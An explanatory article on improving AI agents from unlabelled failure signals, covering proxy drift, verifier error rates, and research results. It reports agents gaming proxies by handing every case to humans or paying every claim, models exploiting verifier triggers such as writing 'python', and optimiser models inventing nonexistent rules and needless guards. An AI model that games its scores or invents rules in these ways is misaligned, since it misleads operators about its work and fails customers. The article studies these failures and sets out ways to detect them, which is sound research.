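# Learning from failure signals without gold-standard labels: how agents drift toward the wrong target, and how to check

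## How an agent improves from failures that nobody has labelled

An AI agent is a language model with tools and instructions that let it carry out a task in several steps, such as looking up an order, reading a policy, issuing a payment and writing a reply. Each run leaves a log, called a trace, of the request, the tool calls and the answer. Traces can be used to improve the agent through an *improvement loop*. The loop starts with a *failure signal*, an automatic or incidental mark that picks out runs that seem to have gone badly. A person or program then changes the agent to make such runs rarer, a score determines whether the change stays, and the cycle repeats.

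In many of these loops, nobody has established what the right answer would have been. A customer who complains about a refund may be right or wrong, and one who was refunded too much may say nothing. The agent therefore learns from a stand-in for what its operators want, and its results on that stand-in can improve while its actual work stays the same or gets worse.

### One turn of the loop

As an invented example, an agent handles refunds for an online shop. The shop's policy grants a full refund within 30 days of delivery and nothing afterwards. The agent can pay, refuse, or hand the conversation to an employee. The shop wants every customer to get what the policy grants, with a clear explanation, and wants its employees to handle only the cases that need them. This is the agent's *target*, which means what the people running it want it to achieve, whether or not anyone can measure it.

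In one week the agent handles 10,000 conversations, and the shop keeps all the logs. The shop counts a conversation as a failure if the customer leaves a bad rating or writes back to complain, which happens in 400 of them. A language model reads a sample of these failures and sorts them into groups. In the largest group, the agent refused customers after the deadline, and the model's guess is that the agent refuses too abruptly. The model drafts a new instruction for the agent to hand the conversation to an employee when a customer disputes a refusal. The shop tries the new version on a tenth of its traffic. Complaints there fall from 4% of conversations to 2.5%, and the shop replaces the old version with the new one.

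Nobody checked any refund against the policy. Some of the 400 customers were complaining about correct refusals, and some of the other 9,600 received refunds that the policy did not allow. The complaint rate is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for the target. A *reference label*, also called a gold-standard label, is a verdict that the shop trusts enough to judge other verdicts by. An employee who knows the policy could produce one by reading a conversation and judging it, but this shop has none.

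Real agents make silent errors. *Learning agent skills from production traces*, an article from Microsoft by Komma, Kim and colleagues, describes a retail support agent that promised a customer a full refund of $33 on a cancelled order. The agent's instructions set a $5 fee for cancelling after two hours, so the correct refund was $28. The system logged no error, the response time was normal, and a customer promised a full refund has no reason to complain. Other traces from the same week contained the same mistake.

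### Why the right answers are missing

Labelling takes experts' time. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams with agents in production or pilot use and surveyed the builders of 86 such systems. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark (a curated set of tasks with expected outputs) and relied on user feedback, monitoring and live comparisons of versions. In regulated fields, where no public data exist, some teams had spent months collecting and labelling cases. *Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (2026) describes engineers who had experts to consult but too few annotators to label all their cases, so they turned the experts' step-by-step guidance into a program that did the labelling. This works only where a rule settles the case, as when computing the right refund. It is much harder for a program to judge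 whether the agent explained a refusal fairly.

Evidence of a failure also often arrives late. The interviews by Pan and colleagues include an insurance agent whose builders got feedback only from real consequences, such as financial losses or delayed approvals for patients. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, describes the same pattern in general terms in *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore introduces new optimization capabilities* (2026), where it says that the worst failures look fine on dashboards and are often discovered through complaints weeks later.

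A compiler and a test suite can check much of a coding agent's work within minutes, but no comparable check exists for a conversation. In *CARE*, a report on a food-delivery service agent, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) point out that no verifier certifies an entire conversation as correct, and that a policy change can make previously correct behaviour wrong. If the refund shop shortens its deadline from 30 days to 14, much of any labelled set it owns immediately goes out of date. These difficulties also affect companies' confidence in their updates. In a survey of 27 AI product companies in *AlphaEval* (2026), 63% had little confidence that their model updates improve their products.

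Labels can sometimes still be collected. In *Agent-in-the-Loop*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had support staff at Airbnb compare suggested replies during live work and record whether they used them and why. This took little extra effort because a person already stood between the model and the customer, which is not the case when an agent talks to customers directly.

### What marks a failure, and what changes in response

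Without reference labels, a failure signal can come from users, the model itself or a second model acting as judge. User reactions include ratings, complaints, follow-up questions and requests for a human. They take almost no effort to collect, but they reflect how customers felt about the outcome, which in refund work depends a good deal on whether they got the money.

Engineers can look for failures without involving a customer by using the model's agreement with itself or its confidence. For agreement, they can run one refund request through the model ten times. If eight runs arrive at 28 dollars and two at 33, they treat 28 as correct and the other two runs as failures. For confidence, they can check the probability the model assigned to its own words and treat a low one as a sign of possible failure. Neither method checks the answer against the refund policy, so if the model misreads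 the policy the same way every time, the runs all agree and the error goes undetected.

A *model judge* is a language model that grades the agent's outputs, usually against a written list of criteria called a rubric. The judge can read the policy and do the subtraction if the rubric requires it and the trace contains the order time, but it also makes errors of its own.

How much of a run the signal covers matters too. AWS's *AGENTREL05-BP02 Facilitate reliable adaptation through evaluation-driven improvement cycles* distinguishes feedback on a single action, a task and a whole session. Automated checks mostly cover actions, and feedback on whole sessions comes mostly from users. A check that every action ran without an error would not have caught the promise of 33 dollars.

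Once the loop has collected failures, it can change the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers, set by training, that determine what the model writes. It can instead change the *harness*, which is the prompts, tools, memory, filters and code around the model that make it an agent. A harness change is usually text or code that someone can read and undo. Fourteen of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed used off-the-shelf models, and one reason teams gave was that they would have to train again for every new base model.

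Changing the weights by imitation requires good answers to imitate. *Reinforcement learning* requires only a score. The model samples several outputs for the same input, a reward function gives each a number, and training adjusts the weights so that outputs with high rewards become likelier and outputs with low rewards less likely. In one common variant, group relative policy optimisation, what counts is how an output compares with the others in its group:

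advantage = (reward of this output − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the refund model writes four replies to one request, and a judge approves three of them (reward 1) and rejects the fourth (reward 0). The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each approved reply gets an advantage of about +0.58 and the rejected one gets about −1.73. Training then makes the approved replies more likely and the rejected one less likely. If all four replies get the same reward, every difference from the mean is zero and the model learns nothing from that request. The formula has no term for whether the judge was right, so if the rejected reply was the only correct refusal, training makes correct refusals rarer.

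The same logic applies to work on the harness, though that work usually involves no such formula. An optimiser, typically another language model, proposes edits, and those that raise the score are kept.

### Loops published in 2026

OpenAI's *Build an Agent Improvement Loop with Traces, Evals, and Codex* (2026) is a tutorial that runs nearly the whole cycle on the harness of a financial analyst agent. The agent answers five questions about a fictional company. A simulated expert and a language model comment on the five traces, a model turns the comments into pass-or-fail tests, and an optimiser ranks changes for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to implement. By default, a single model, GPT-5.5, acts as agent, commentator, test writer, judge and optimiser. In the printed run, the traces passed all five tests, but this is weak evidence of quality because the model wrote the tests with those same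 traces in its input. OpenAI recommends that people check whether the tests measure what matters. It says that teams commonly start by having developers approve each change, then automate more as they come to trust the tests.

*Pioneer Agent* (Atreja, White and colleagues, 2026), from the company Fastino Labs, changes the model's weights instead. The system starts from logs in which a model judge or a person has marked each output as pass or fail and supplied a correction. It groups the failures, discards those that training cannot fix, and tests the deployed model on new inputs to confirm that each weakness is systematic. Then it trains a new version on corrected examples, similar-looking cases with different answers, and some of the data from any earlier task training. By default, the new version must score 96% on the failures and may break at most two cases that used to work. The same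 judging method produces the original verdicts and scores the new version, so the judge's mistakes can affect both.

Atreja and colleagues tested the system on synthetic logs with a growing share of corrupted examples. On school mathematics problems, its accuracy rose from 75.9% to 81.2%, while a comparison model that retrained on every log without filtering fell from 71.6% to 64.7%. The comparison model trained partly on its own uncorrected wrong answers. The comparison somewhat favors the system, which keeps its previous version whenever retraining makes things worse, so its accuracy cannot fall. The 43 points in the abstract's statement that naive retraining "degrades by up to 43 points" are the final gap between the two methods on a trivia benchmark, where the naively retrained model lost less than one point over the three noisy stages.

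A third system, ALP, from the company LithosAI, edits an agent's whole harness. According to *Autonomous Agent Learning in Production* (2026), each session freezes a sample of recent requests and a rubric. A language model then proposes edits to the agent's source code, a judge scores the results, and the search drops any version that another version beats on both pass rate and cost. A human decides what goes live. The judge, in the paper's phrase, "stands in for ground truth", but the published tests replaced it with exact checkers on coding benchmarks. On TerminalBench, the pass rate rose from 64.0% to 80.1% while the cost per task fell from $1.31 to $0.53. The search therefore works when the score is correct, but its behaviour with a fallible judge is still untested.

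The large cloud companies now sell the same cycle. AWS's documentation page *Recommendations* describes a service that takes an agent's traces and an evaluator, which the customer names "as the reward signal", and returns a rewritten prompt, with a note to review and test it before use. In November 2026 Microsoft published a guide to running the cycle on a schedule, with an order-refund agent among its examples. In that version, people review the labels and an engineer reviews each proposed change. It is less clear how many companies run such loops, and there is no evidence that most agents improve this way. In the 2025 survey by Pan and colleagues, only 9% of deployed agents had prompts written with an automatic optimiser, and Microsoft's optimiser was still in preview in November 2026, according to InfoQ's *Microsoft Foundry Adds an Optimization Loop for Production Agents* (2026).

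### When the score and the task come apart

In the refund shop example, the instruction to hand over disputed refusals lowered complaints, so the next version of the agent hands over any customer who sounds annoyed, and the version after that hands over every request that isn't clearly within the deadline. Complaints fall each time because customers who reach an employee rarely complain about the agent. After a few months, the agent settles only the easy requests, and the employees whose time it was supposed to save are as busy as before. The agent has moved toward what the proxy rewards and away from the target, which is called *drift*.

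Before the loop began, the complaint rate was a decent guide, because weeks with many botched refunds also had many complaints. It stopped being a decent guide once it was used to choose which version of the agent to keep. This is an example of *Goodhart's law*, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its target once someone optimises it. The law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in the 1970s. It has several variants, with different remedies.

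*Reward hacking* is behaviour that scores well on the proxy in a way that fails the target. Examples include handing every hard case to a human and paying every claim, which reduces complaints even more. Neither requires intent, because training or selection makes rewarded behaviour more frequent. A surge in handovers does not prove that complaints were the cause. When Jiang and colleagues trained their service model on preferences between responses, using a small set of repaired failures, it began handing cases over immediately and passed 15.1% of simulated cases.

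Whether an imperfect signal misleads an agent depends largely on the kind of error it contains. Suppose customers approve of good runs and disapprove of bad ones, except that one in ten presses the wrong button, however the run went. If one version of the agent is right in 90% of its runs and another in 80%, their approval rates will be 82% and 74%. The better version still leads, by eight points instead of ten, but the shop needs somewhat more conversations to be sure of it. Such *random error* does its damage when samples are small, because a worse version can then win by luck. The AWS guidance warns that noisy feedback can make agents behave worse if they modify themselves while running. Larger samples and a test before release are a reasonable remedy.

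Now suppose that nobody presses the wrong button, but half of the customers whom the agent correctly refuses complain anyway, and nobody complains about getting too much. One request in five falls outside the policy. An agent that makes no mistakes then has a complaint rate of 10%, while an agent that pays everyone has a complaint rate of zero but is wrong in 20% of its conversations. A larger sample doesn't help, because a million conversations would only make the shop more certain that the agent that pays everyone is better. The error is *systematic*: it depends on a property of the output (whether the customer got paid), and the agent can learn to produce that property. The shop cannot tell from complaint counts alone which kind of error it has. To find out, it needs to compare at least some of its failure marks with verdicts that it trusts.

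## Working out which errors the failure signal makes

A failure signal can pass a bad run (a *missed failure*) or fail a good one (a *false alarm*). Much of what researchers know about these errors comes from work on *verifiers*, which are programs or models that check answers in mathematics and code. Papers on verifiers treat an approval as the positive result, so they call a missed failure a "false positive" and a false alarm a "false negative".

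### Counting both kinds of error

Suppose the refund shop now handles 100,000 conversations, and we know whether the agent failed in each one. The agent failed in 5% of them. The signal flags 80% of the failures and 5% of the good conversations.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent failed | 4,000 | 1,000 (missed failures) | 5,000 |
| Agent did well | 4,750 (false alarms) | 90,250 | 95,000 |
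| Total | 8,750 | 91,250 | 100,000 |

The missed-failure rate is 1,000 out of 5,000, or 20%, and the false-alarm rate is 5%. *Youden's J* is 1 minus the sum of the two rates, here 1 − 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.75. A perfect signal has a J of 1. A signal that flags good and bad runs equally often has a J of 0, and one that flags good runs more often than bad ones has a negative J.

Even with a J of 0.75, only 4,000 of the 8,750 flags (46%) are right, because good conversations outnumber failures by 19 to 1. If the agent improved until it failed in only 1% of conversations, the same signal would flag 800 real failures and 4,950 good conversations. Only 14% of its flags would then be right, although J would still be 0.75. An engineer who changed the agent to prevent whatever got flagged would mostly be changing behaviour that was fine.

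Employees who read only the flagged conversations would find the false alarms but none of the missed failures. If the signal had missed 10,000 failures instead of 1,000, the flagged pile would still contain 4,000 real failures and 4,750 false alarms, but the missed-failure rate would be 71% and J would be 0.23. Employees can distinguish these cases only by reading a sample of the unflagged conversations. This is slow when the signal is decent. With 1,000 missed failures, about one unflagged conversation in 91 is bad, so a random sample of 300 would contain about three.

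The two rates can differ widely in real signals. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) estimated both rates for several reward models (models trained to score outputs). A reward model for mathematics approved only 2% of wrong answers but rejected 39% of right ones, giving a J of 0.59. A reward model for code approved 53% of bad programs and rejected 23% of good ones, giving a J of 0.24.

### Why random error mostly slows learning

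Now suppose an engineer trains the agent with this signal, giving a reward of 1 to a run that the signal lets pass and 0 to a run that it flags. Call the missed-failure rate *m* and the false-alarm rate *a*. A bad run earns 1 only if the signal misses it, so its average reward is *m*. A good run earns 1 unless it sets off a false alarm, so its average reward is 1 − *a*. If the true reward is 1 for a good run and 0 for a bad one, a single formula covers both:

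expected reward = m + (1 − m − a) × true reward = m + J × true reward

With the shop's figures, a bad run earns 0.20 on average and a good one 0.95. Training that compares outputs for the same request subtracts the group's mean, which removes the constant *m* and leaves the true difference multiplied by J. In a group where half the runs are good, a perfect signal puts the good ones 0.5 above the mean, and this signal puts them 0.375 above it on average. The updates still point the right way but are smaller. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a synthesis of 58 studies of verifier errors, note that the scaling is exact when training only subtracts the mean. Dividing by the standard deviation, as group relative policy optimisation does, adds another factor.

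The same factor shrinks the measured difference between two versions of a harness. In the earlier example where one customer in ten pressed the wrong button, J was 0.8, so a true lead of ten points showed up as eight.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what J implies for a whole training run. They consider a single problem and let *p* be the probability that the model gives a bad answer to it. In the simplest case, their equation is:

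rate of change of p = −η × (J ÷ σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

Here η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the signal's rewards. Every factor except J is positive while *p* lies between 0 and 1, so the sign of J decides the direction. Bad answers die out if J is positive and take over if it is negative, and if J is zero, the mix of answers changes only by chance. As long as J is positive, noise affects how fast the agent learns but not where it ends up, which Rad and colleagues call "rate, not fate". By their estimate, a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps needed.

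This assumes that the learning steps are small, that random variation in sampling averages out, and that the model sometimes gets the problem right before training starts. It also assumes that all bad answers are equally likely to be missed and all good answers are equally likely to be wrongly flagged. The equation leaves out the penalty that many training set-ups impose for moving away from the original model. With that penalty, *p* settles somewhere between 0 and 1 at a point that depends on J, so a noisier signal can leave the model permanently worse.

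To test the prediction, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on about 10,000 Python problems. They randomly flipped the verdicts of unit tests (short programs that check code) at chosen rates. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems.

| Missed-failure rate | False-alarm rate | J | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
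| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The reversal at zero is clear, because a J of only −0.1 destroyed the model's ability to solve the problems. The other half of the prediction is harder to judge. Training stopped after two passes through the data, so these runs don't show whether the model trained at a J of 0.3 would eventually have reached 20.8%.

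At the same J of 0.3, missed failures do more harm than false alarms, and Rad and colleagues advise treating missed failures as especially dangerous. The difference comes from the σ in their equation. When a model solves 13% of its attempts and the only errors are false alarms, approvals are rare and always right, which makes σ small and learning more than twice as fast as with missed failures alone. But for an agent that already succeeds in 95% of its runs, learning is, by the same equation, nearly four times as fast with missed failures alone as with false alarms alone, because every flag marks a real failure. The experiments did not include a model that good, so the advice may not suit a mature agent whose signal makes purely random errors.

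### How much random error training has survived

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested much higher error rates in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems and inverted the reward for every answer to a randomly chosen share of them. With 40% of the questions flipped, J is only 0.2, but the model's accuracy on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 competition problems, still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% with correct rewards. With 50% flipped, J is zero, and training failed.

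This tolerance may not be general. In the same paper, the model reached 70.21% when the reward counted only phrases such as "First I need to" and ignored the answer, though it got worse later as its reasoning grew too long to finish. Most of the gain on MATH-500 evidently didn't require learning which answers were right. The benchmark may also have been familiar to the model. Gupta and Joshi report that a sister model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, while Llama-3.1-8B managed 3.8%. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that methods that trained Qwen2.5 successfully on noisy or random rewards did not work on the Llama and OLMo model families.

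Llama-3.1-8B also did much worse in the experiments by Lv and colleagues. Gupta and Joshi describe it as collapsing when 30% of questions were flipped, although J was 0.4 and a positive J predicts only slower learning. Lv and colleagues attribute this to the model's weaker reasoning before training.

In code, the best-known argument for tolerating verifier errors comes from Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems and sometimes inverted all the test results for a group of answers. Late in training, the average score was within one point of the clean baseline at error rates up to 20% and within about two points at 30%, but it dropped substantially at 40%. These are averages over three to six runs, and the uncertainty is wider than the differences. At 20%, the interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a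 gain of 1.8.

The same experiments show that two kinds of random error can do different amounts of damage at the same frequency. At an error rate of 10%, inverting whole groups lowered the best score from the clean baseline of 0.900 to 0.891, while inverting single answers lowered it to 0.864. Lv and colleagues had expected inverting single answers to be nearly harmless. The formula for the advantage may explain why it isn't. If the signal inverts a group of eight correct answers, all eight get an advantage of 0 and the model learns nothing from that group. If it inverts just one of the eight, that answer gets an advantage of about −2.65, and training strongly discourages a correct answer.

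### Errors that the agent can learn to trigger

All of these experiments introduced errors at random. Results differ when an error is systematic, and especially when it is *exploitable*, meaning that the agent can learn to produce the property that triggers it. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added such errors to an otherwise perfect verifier. Their models had to add and subtract decimal numbers. A program can always compute the right answer to these problems, so the researchers could track true accuracy separately from reward. The figures below are for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which started at about 21% accuracy.

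| Error planted in the verifier | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| None | 85.6% |
| Approves a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2% |
| Approves wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% |
| Approves any output containing "Certainly" | 64.3% |
| Approves any output containing "python" | 0.6% |

With "Certainly", the model began its answers with the word and still did mostly sound arithmetic. Soon every output earned the full reward, so learning stopped. With "python", the model learned to write something that looked like a program, followed by an invented result. It couldn't run the code, so this behaviour ruined its answers.

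Measuring J would not have revealed this problem. The "python" verifier never rejected a right answer, so its J equaled one minus the missed-failure rate and could not be negative. The equation from Rad and colleagues therefore predicts that accuracy would rise or, at worst, stay the same. But their model assumes that every wrong answer has the same chance of approval. Here, wrong answers earned 1 if they had the trigger and 0 otherwise, so training made the rewarded wrong answers more likely. A low initial error rate doesn't prevent this, because the rate rises as the trigger becomes more common. Egashira and colleagues also halved the range of near misses that the verifier accepted, limiting it to one side of the right answer. This lowered the initial error rate but made the outcome worse, probably because it pushed the model toward consistently over- or underestimating.

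To predict which triggers do harm, they defined a trigger's *conditional advantage* as the average advantage, computed with true rewards, of the outputs that contain it. A negative value means that those outputs are worse than average. They then trained a separate model for each of 51 three-word phrases. Common phrases with negative values tended to cause collapse, while common phrases with positive values tended to cause a standstill. Rare phrases with negative values mostly disappeared before the model could exploit them. In OLMo3-7B, for example, "reason step by" and "let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage (−0.13 and −0.14), but the first occurred in 12.8% of initial outputs and the second in 5.9%. Rewarding "reason step by" reduced accuracy to 2%, while the model trained with "let me verify" reached 89%.

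Reliability matters as well as frequency. When writing "python" got a wrong answer approved only half the time, the model did not exploit it, and training was only slightly slower than with a perfect verifier. A wrong answer with "python" then earns 0.5 on average, which is less than ordinary arithmetic earns once the model gets most of its sums right. When the trigger worked 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not collapse completely. The agent's starting habits also matter. An instruction-tuned model that never wrote "python" trained normally with the same faulty verifier.

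False alarms, even extreme ones, did much less harm in these tests. When the verifier rejected every right answer written in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and its accuracy recovered. But it could recover only because it had another way to give a right answer. In the refund shop, the agent must refuse a customer outside the policy, and however it words the refusal, the customer still gets no refund. In the complaint pattern described earlier, half of these customers complain about a correct refusal and none complain about an undeserved refund. The false-alarm rate for their requests is therefore 50% and the missed-failure rate is 100%, so J is 1 − 1 − 0.5 = −0.5. Training would teach the agent to pay these customers even if J over all conversations were well above zero.

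Egashira and colleagues alternated the faulty verifier with a perfect one, and one perfect step in ten was mostly enough to get the stalled runs improving again. Correcting the "python" collapse required the perfect verifier at every second step. In most cases the trigger stayed in the outputs, alongside correct reasoning.

### Errors that persist without spreading

A persistent error does not always give the agent something it can use elsewhere. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied errors that nobody had planted. MBPP, a collection of short Python tasks, has about three tests per task, and some wrong programs pass them every time. An extended version has about 105 tests per task. Zhang trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same 250 tasks, using either the original tests or the extended set as the reward, in five runs of 400 steps each, and preregistered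 the main analyses.

The leaky tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, which would have misled anyone judging progress by it. On held-out tasks, scored with the extra tests, the model trained on the leaky tests finished only 0.20 points behind, with a 95% upper bound of 0.75 points on the gap. The share of wrongly rewarded programs stayed level from the first steps. About 48% of those programs contained real bugs. The rest were wrong only by the standard of the extra tests, which have faults of their own. The 55 programs in the largest group of buggy ones were all different and shared no trick that would have worked on other tasks. The lack of a common trick probably explains why the damage stayed small, though the models were small and training was short.

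Wrong reference answers can do more damage. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with its own wrong answers as the reference answers. It scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than the same model trained on correct answers, and no better than a model rewarded only for putting an answer in a box. Averaged over several benchmarks, the loss grew steadily with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 at 100%. Training on these labels rewards mistakes the model already tended to make. Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself carries the same danger. Methods that correct training for known error rates did not help, because they assume random errors.

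Zhu and Kang also found a flaw in earlier evidence for tolerance. They removed 16.4% of the supposedly wrong labels used in a previous study, mostly because those labels were right. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) used a similar method and found more mixed results. The study replaced correct labels with the model's most common wrong answer, and Qwen models still improved on new problems with nearly all labels corrupted. Llama models earned high rewards in training but did poorly on new problems. This study also used an automatic verifier to identify wrong answers, so some of the corrupted labels may have been right.

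### When an imperfect signal is good enough

The results of Plesner and colleagues and of Egashira and colleagues are therefore compatible. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a problem came up, so no behaviour could reliably earn a wrong approval. They acknowledge that their controlled experiments leave out persistent blind spots. When they replaced the tests with a model as verifier, whose mistakes need not be random, the best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter verifier and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. Each figure comes from a single run, and the two verifiers differ both in how often they err and in the kinds of errors they make.

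Gupta and Joshi resolve most of the conflicts in the literature by asking whether the model can find an error and reproduce it. That is a better guide than the error rate, but the evidence for it is narrow. Of the 46 studies in their synthesis that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and most used mathematics. They found no training studies of agents that work through long tasks with tools. Applying the result to a refund agent is an extrapolation, but a cautious one, because an agent has more ways to get a good signal in a conversation than in decimal sums.

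### What to measure before training on a signal

The shop should first estimate both error rates from trusted verdicts on flagged and unflagged runs. The refund example shows that a single J for the whole agent is not enough, so the shop should calculate J separately for requests inside and outside the policy, and for any other groups of requests that customers or judges might react to differently. Where J is zero or negative, more training on the failure signal wastes computing power or makes the agent worse.

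The next step is to look for properties that the missed failures share, such as a payment, a handover, a long apology or a particular phrase. For each one, the shop can count how often the agent already produces it and use the trusted verdicts to check whether runs containing it are better or worse than average. A common property that occurs in worse runs and that the signal reliably misses is the pattern that led to collapse in the arithmetic experiments. A rare property is less worrying at first, but a later version of the agent may produce it more often.

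An engineer can find some errors without labelling any real cases. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) starts from a known right answer and rewrites it without changing its meaning, so any rejection is a false alarm. An engineer can also change a right answer to make it wrong, in which case any approval is a missed failure. To test a model judge in the refund shop, for example, an engineer could take a reply that correctly promises $28, change the amount to $33, and see whether the judge still approves. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of common mathematics verifiers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same correct rewrites.

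It also helps to sample outputs from the agent before training and score them with a stricter check than the one that will supply the reward. Zhang did this with 16 programs per task. The tasks where wrong programs passed the reward check before training were largely the ones where training later rewarded wrong programs (a rank correlation of 0.80). The audit located the errors but could not predict how much harm they would do.

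These measurements soon go out of date because training changes the outputs that the signal scores. In the arithmetic experiments, the verifier that accepted near misses was approving almost every wrong answer by about step 50 of 500. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training. If the training loop keeps running, the shop would need to repeat the measurement on fresh conversations from each new version of the agent.

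## Confirming that a failure happened and finding its cause

In the earlier table of 100,000 refund conversations, fewer than half of the flags marked real failures. Even a real failure may come from a faulty tool or an unclear policy, and changing the agent would not fix either. Before the agent is changed, somebody has to confirm that the run failed and that the agent was at fault.

### Failures that never happened

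A language model that reads traces to find failures can invent one. In *Phantom Guardrails*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a test in which the right response is to change nothing. A program generates short games on a board of sixteen squares. An optimiser model reads twelve games in which every move is tagged "legal". It can then switch on any of four guards, which are small pieces of code wrapped around the game-playing agent. One guard blocks "a special-rule violation". The only violation of that kind in the game's code is an illegal castling move, which the generator cannot produce. An exact checker reads the game records, so nobody has to judge whether a violation occurred.

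Five models each tried this twelve times on every type of game. They switched on the guard in all 60 runs when the researchers inserted a real violation, and in none when the games had no distinctive features. But when a few games happened to repeat a square, which breaks no rule, the models switched it on in 15 of the 60 runs. One model, GLM-5.1, justified this by citing a nonexistent "special rule that a cell cannot be played twice". GLM-5.1 accounted for 11 of those 15 runs and two of the other models for none, so the overall rate of 25% is a poor guide to how any particular model behaves.

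In these single proposals, the invention required three conditions:

- The pattern had to resemble a familiar rule. Repeated squares recall real rules of board games. Three other patterns, such as moves that all fell in one column, led to no inventions in 180 runs.
- The instructions had to presuppose failures. The original wording told the model that it was looking at "failing games". With a neutral wording, the count fell from 15 to 0 of 60.
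- The rules had to be open-ended. One added note that the tags covered every rule of the game also reduced the count to 0 of 60.

An ordinary improvement loop often meets the last two conditions, because its operators ask for fixes to failures and rarely have a complete list of what counts as a failure.

A score that only counts suppressed failures gives no reason to remove such a guard once it is in place, because all twelve games are free of failures with or without it. Wang and colleagues ran a loop that could only add guards and accepted any addition that did not lower the score. The useless guard was present in 1 of 60 runs after one round and in 11 after four. Under a stricter loop, which accepted only additions that raised the score, the guard still entered 2 of 60 runs because the optimiser proposed it together with guards that fixed real failures. Both loops used neutral instructions.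 DeepSeek-V4-Flash had invented no failures in single proposals but added the guard in 5 of its 12 runs under the more permissive loop, so a model that passes a one-off test may still invent failures inside a loop.

An acceptance test that required evidence solved the problem. For each guard, the optimiser had to name a game containing a failure that the guard would remove, and the checker verified the claim. The two useful guards were then included in all 60 runs and the useless one in none. Asking a model to reconsider is a weaker remedy. In a related experiment, models asked to reconsider removed a useless component 88% of the time, but when a falsified record listed a useful component as worthless, they deleted it 96% of the time.

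The guard in this game had no effect on play, but an invented rule in the refund shop could cost money. If several complaints mention a late courier, an optimiser might add a rule that the agent must refund customers for late deliveries. Complaints would then fall, so the loop would keep the rule. As in the game, the shop can require the optimiser to cite evidence, but it has no exact checker, so a person or a second model would have to compare each cited conversation with the policy.

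### Failures that raise no alarm

Careful confirmation of flags does nothing about failures that raise no flag. Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026), in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, studied programs that agents write, improve over several rounds and then leave to run without a model. In some formats, the instructions asked the agents to add checks on whatever the program's rules relied on. The researchers then changed the environment without notice, for example by altering what an action did or how a service answered. They counted a failure when a program kept less than half of its earlier score. These are the results for programs that Codex wrote:

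| Domain | Failures | Missed by the program's own checks | Missed by a simple outcome rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest (arcade game) | 168 | 52% | 7% |
| Kangaroo (arcade game) | 22 | 55% | 9% |
| Scaling a web service | 25 | 64% | 8% |
| AppWorld (daily report from several apps) | 28 | 89% | not available |
| Craftax (survival game) | 8 | 0% | 25% |

The outcome rule raises an alarm when a run achieves less than half of the program's usual number of successes, such as levels cleared or hours in which the service met its targets. In the first three domains, it also raised an alarm in at most 5% of runs in an unchanged environment. The rule works only when the program can count its successes while it runs. An AppWorld program cannot check whether its report is correct, so the rule cannot be used there.

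The checks mostly missed failures because they tested the wrong things. In Seaquest, a submarine rescues divers, and one program checked that touching a diver added one to the number on board. The researchers then made the divers swim away. The submarine never touched another diver, so the check produced no result and raised no alarm when rescues fell from 3.6 per game to zero.

The same agents could usually repair such failures. When the researchers called Codex back without telling it what had changed, it repaired 69 of 77 unreported failures in Seaquest, all 37 in the web service and all 55 in AppWorld. In replays of ten-day Seaquest deployments, unrepaired programs kept 35% of their normal output. Calling Codex whenever the program's own checks raised an alarm increased this to 46%, and calling it on the day of the change increased it to 86%. Even a perfect repairer would have reached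 only about 47% if it still depended on the program's own checks.

Codex wrote much better checks after Cao and colleagues added a paragraph explaining that nobody would watch the program and that only a failed check would call its author back. In new programs, the share of missed failures fell from 69% to 6% in Seaquest and from 95% to 0% in AppWorld. The Seaquest programs now checked that rescues continued at a reasonable pace, and without these checks they would still have missed 70% of failures. The AppWorld programs compared answers from independent requests for the same information. With the same paragraph, three open-weight models still missed between 84% and 100% of AppWorld failures.

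More sensitive monitoring produces more false alarms. When Codex was told to record every kind of object and the range of every number, the resulting monitors missed nothing but raised an alarm in 99.8% of unchanged games. A general monitor that compared each run with 20 normal ones missed few failures in the first three domains, but it also flagged more than half of the changes that did no serious harm.

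The exact percentages are uncertain because a few environment changes caused most of the failures. When Cao and colleagues pooled all programs written under the standard instructions and accounted for this clustering, only the AppWorld interval stayed above one half. The effect of stating the purpose is large enough to remain clear despite this clustering in both domains where they tested it with Codex.

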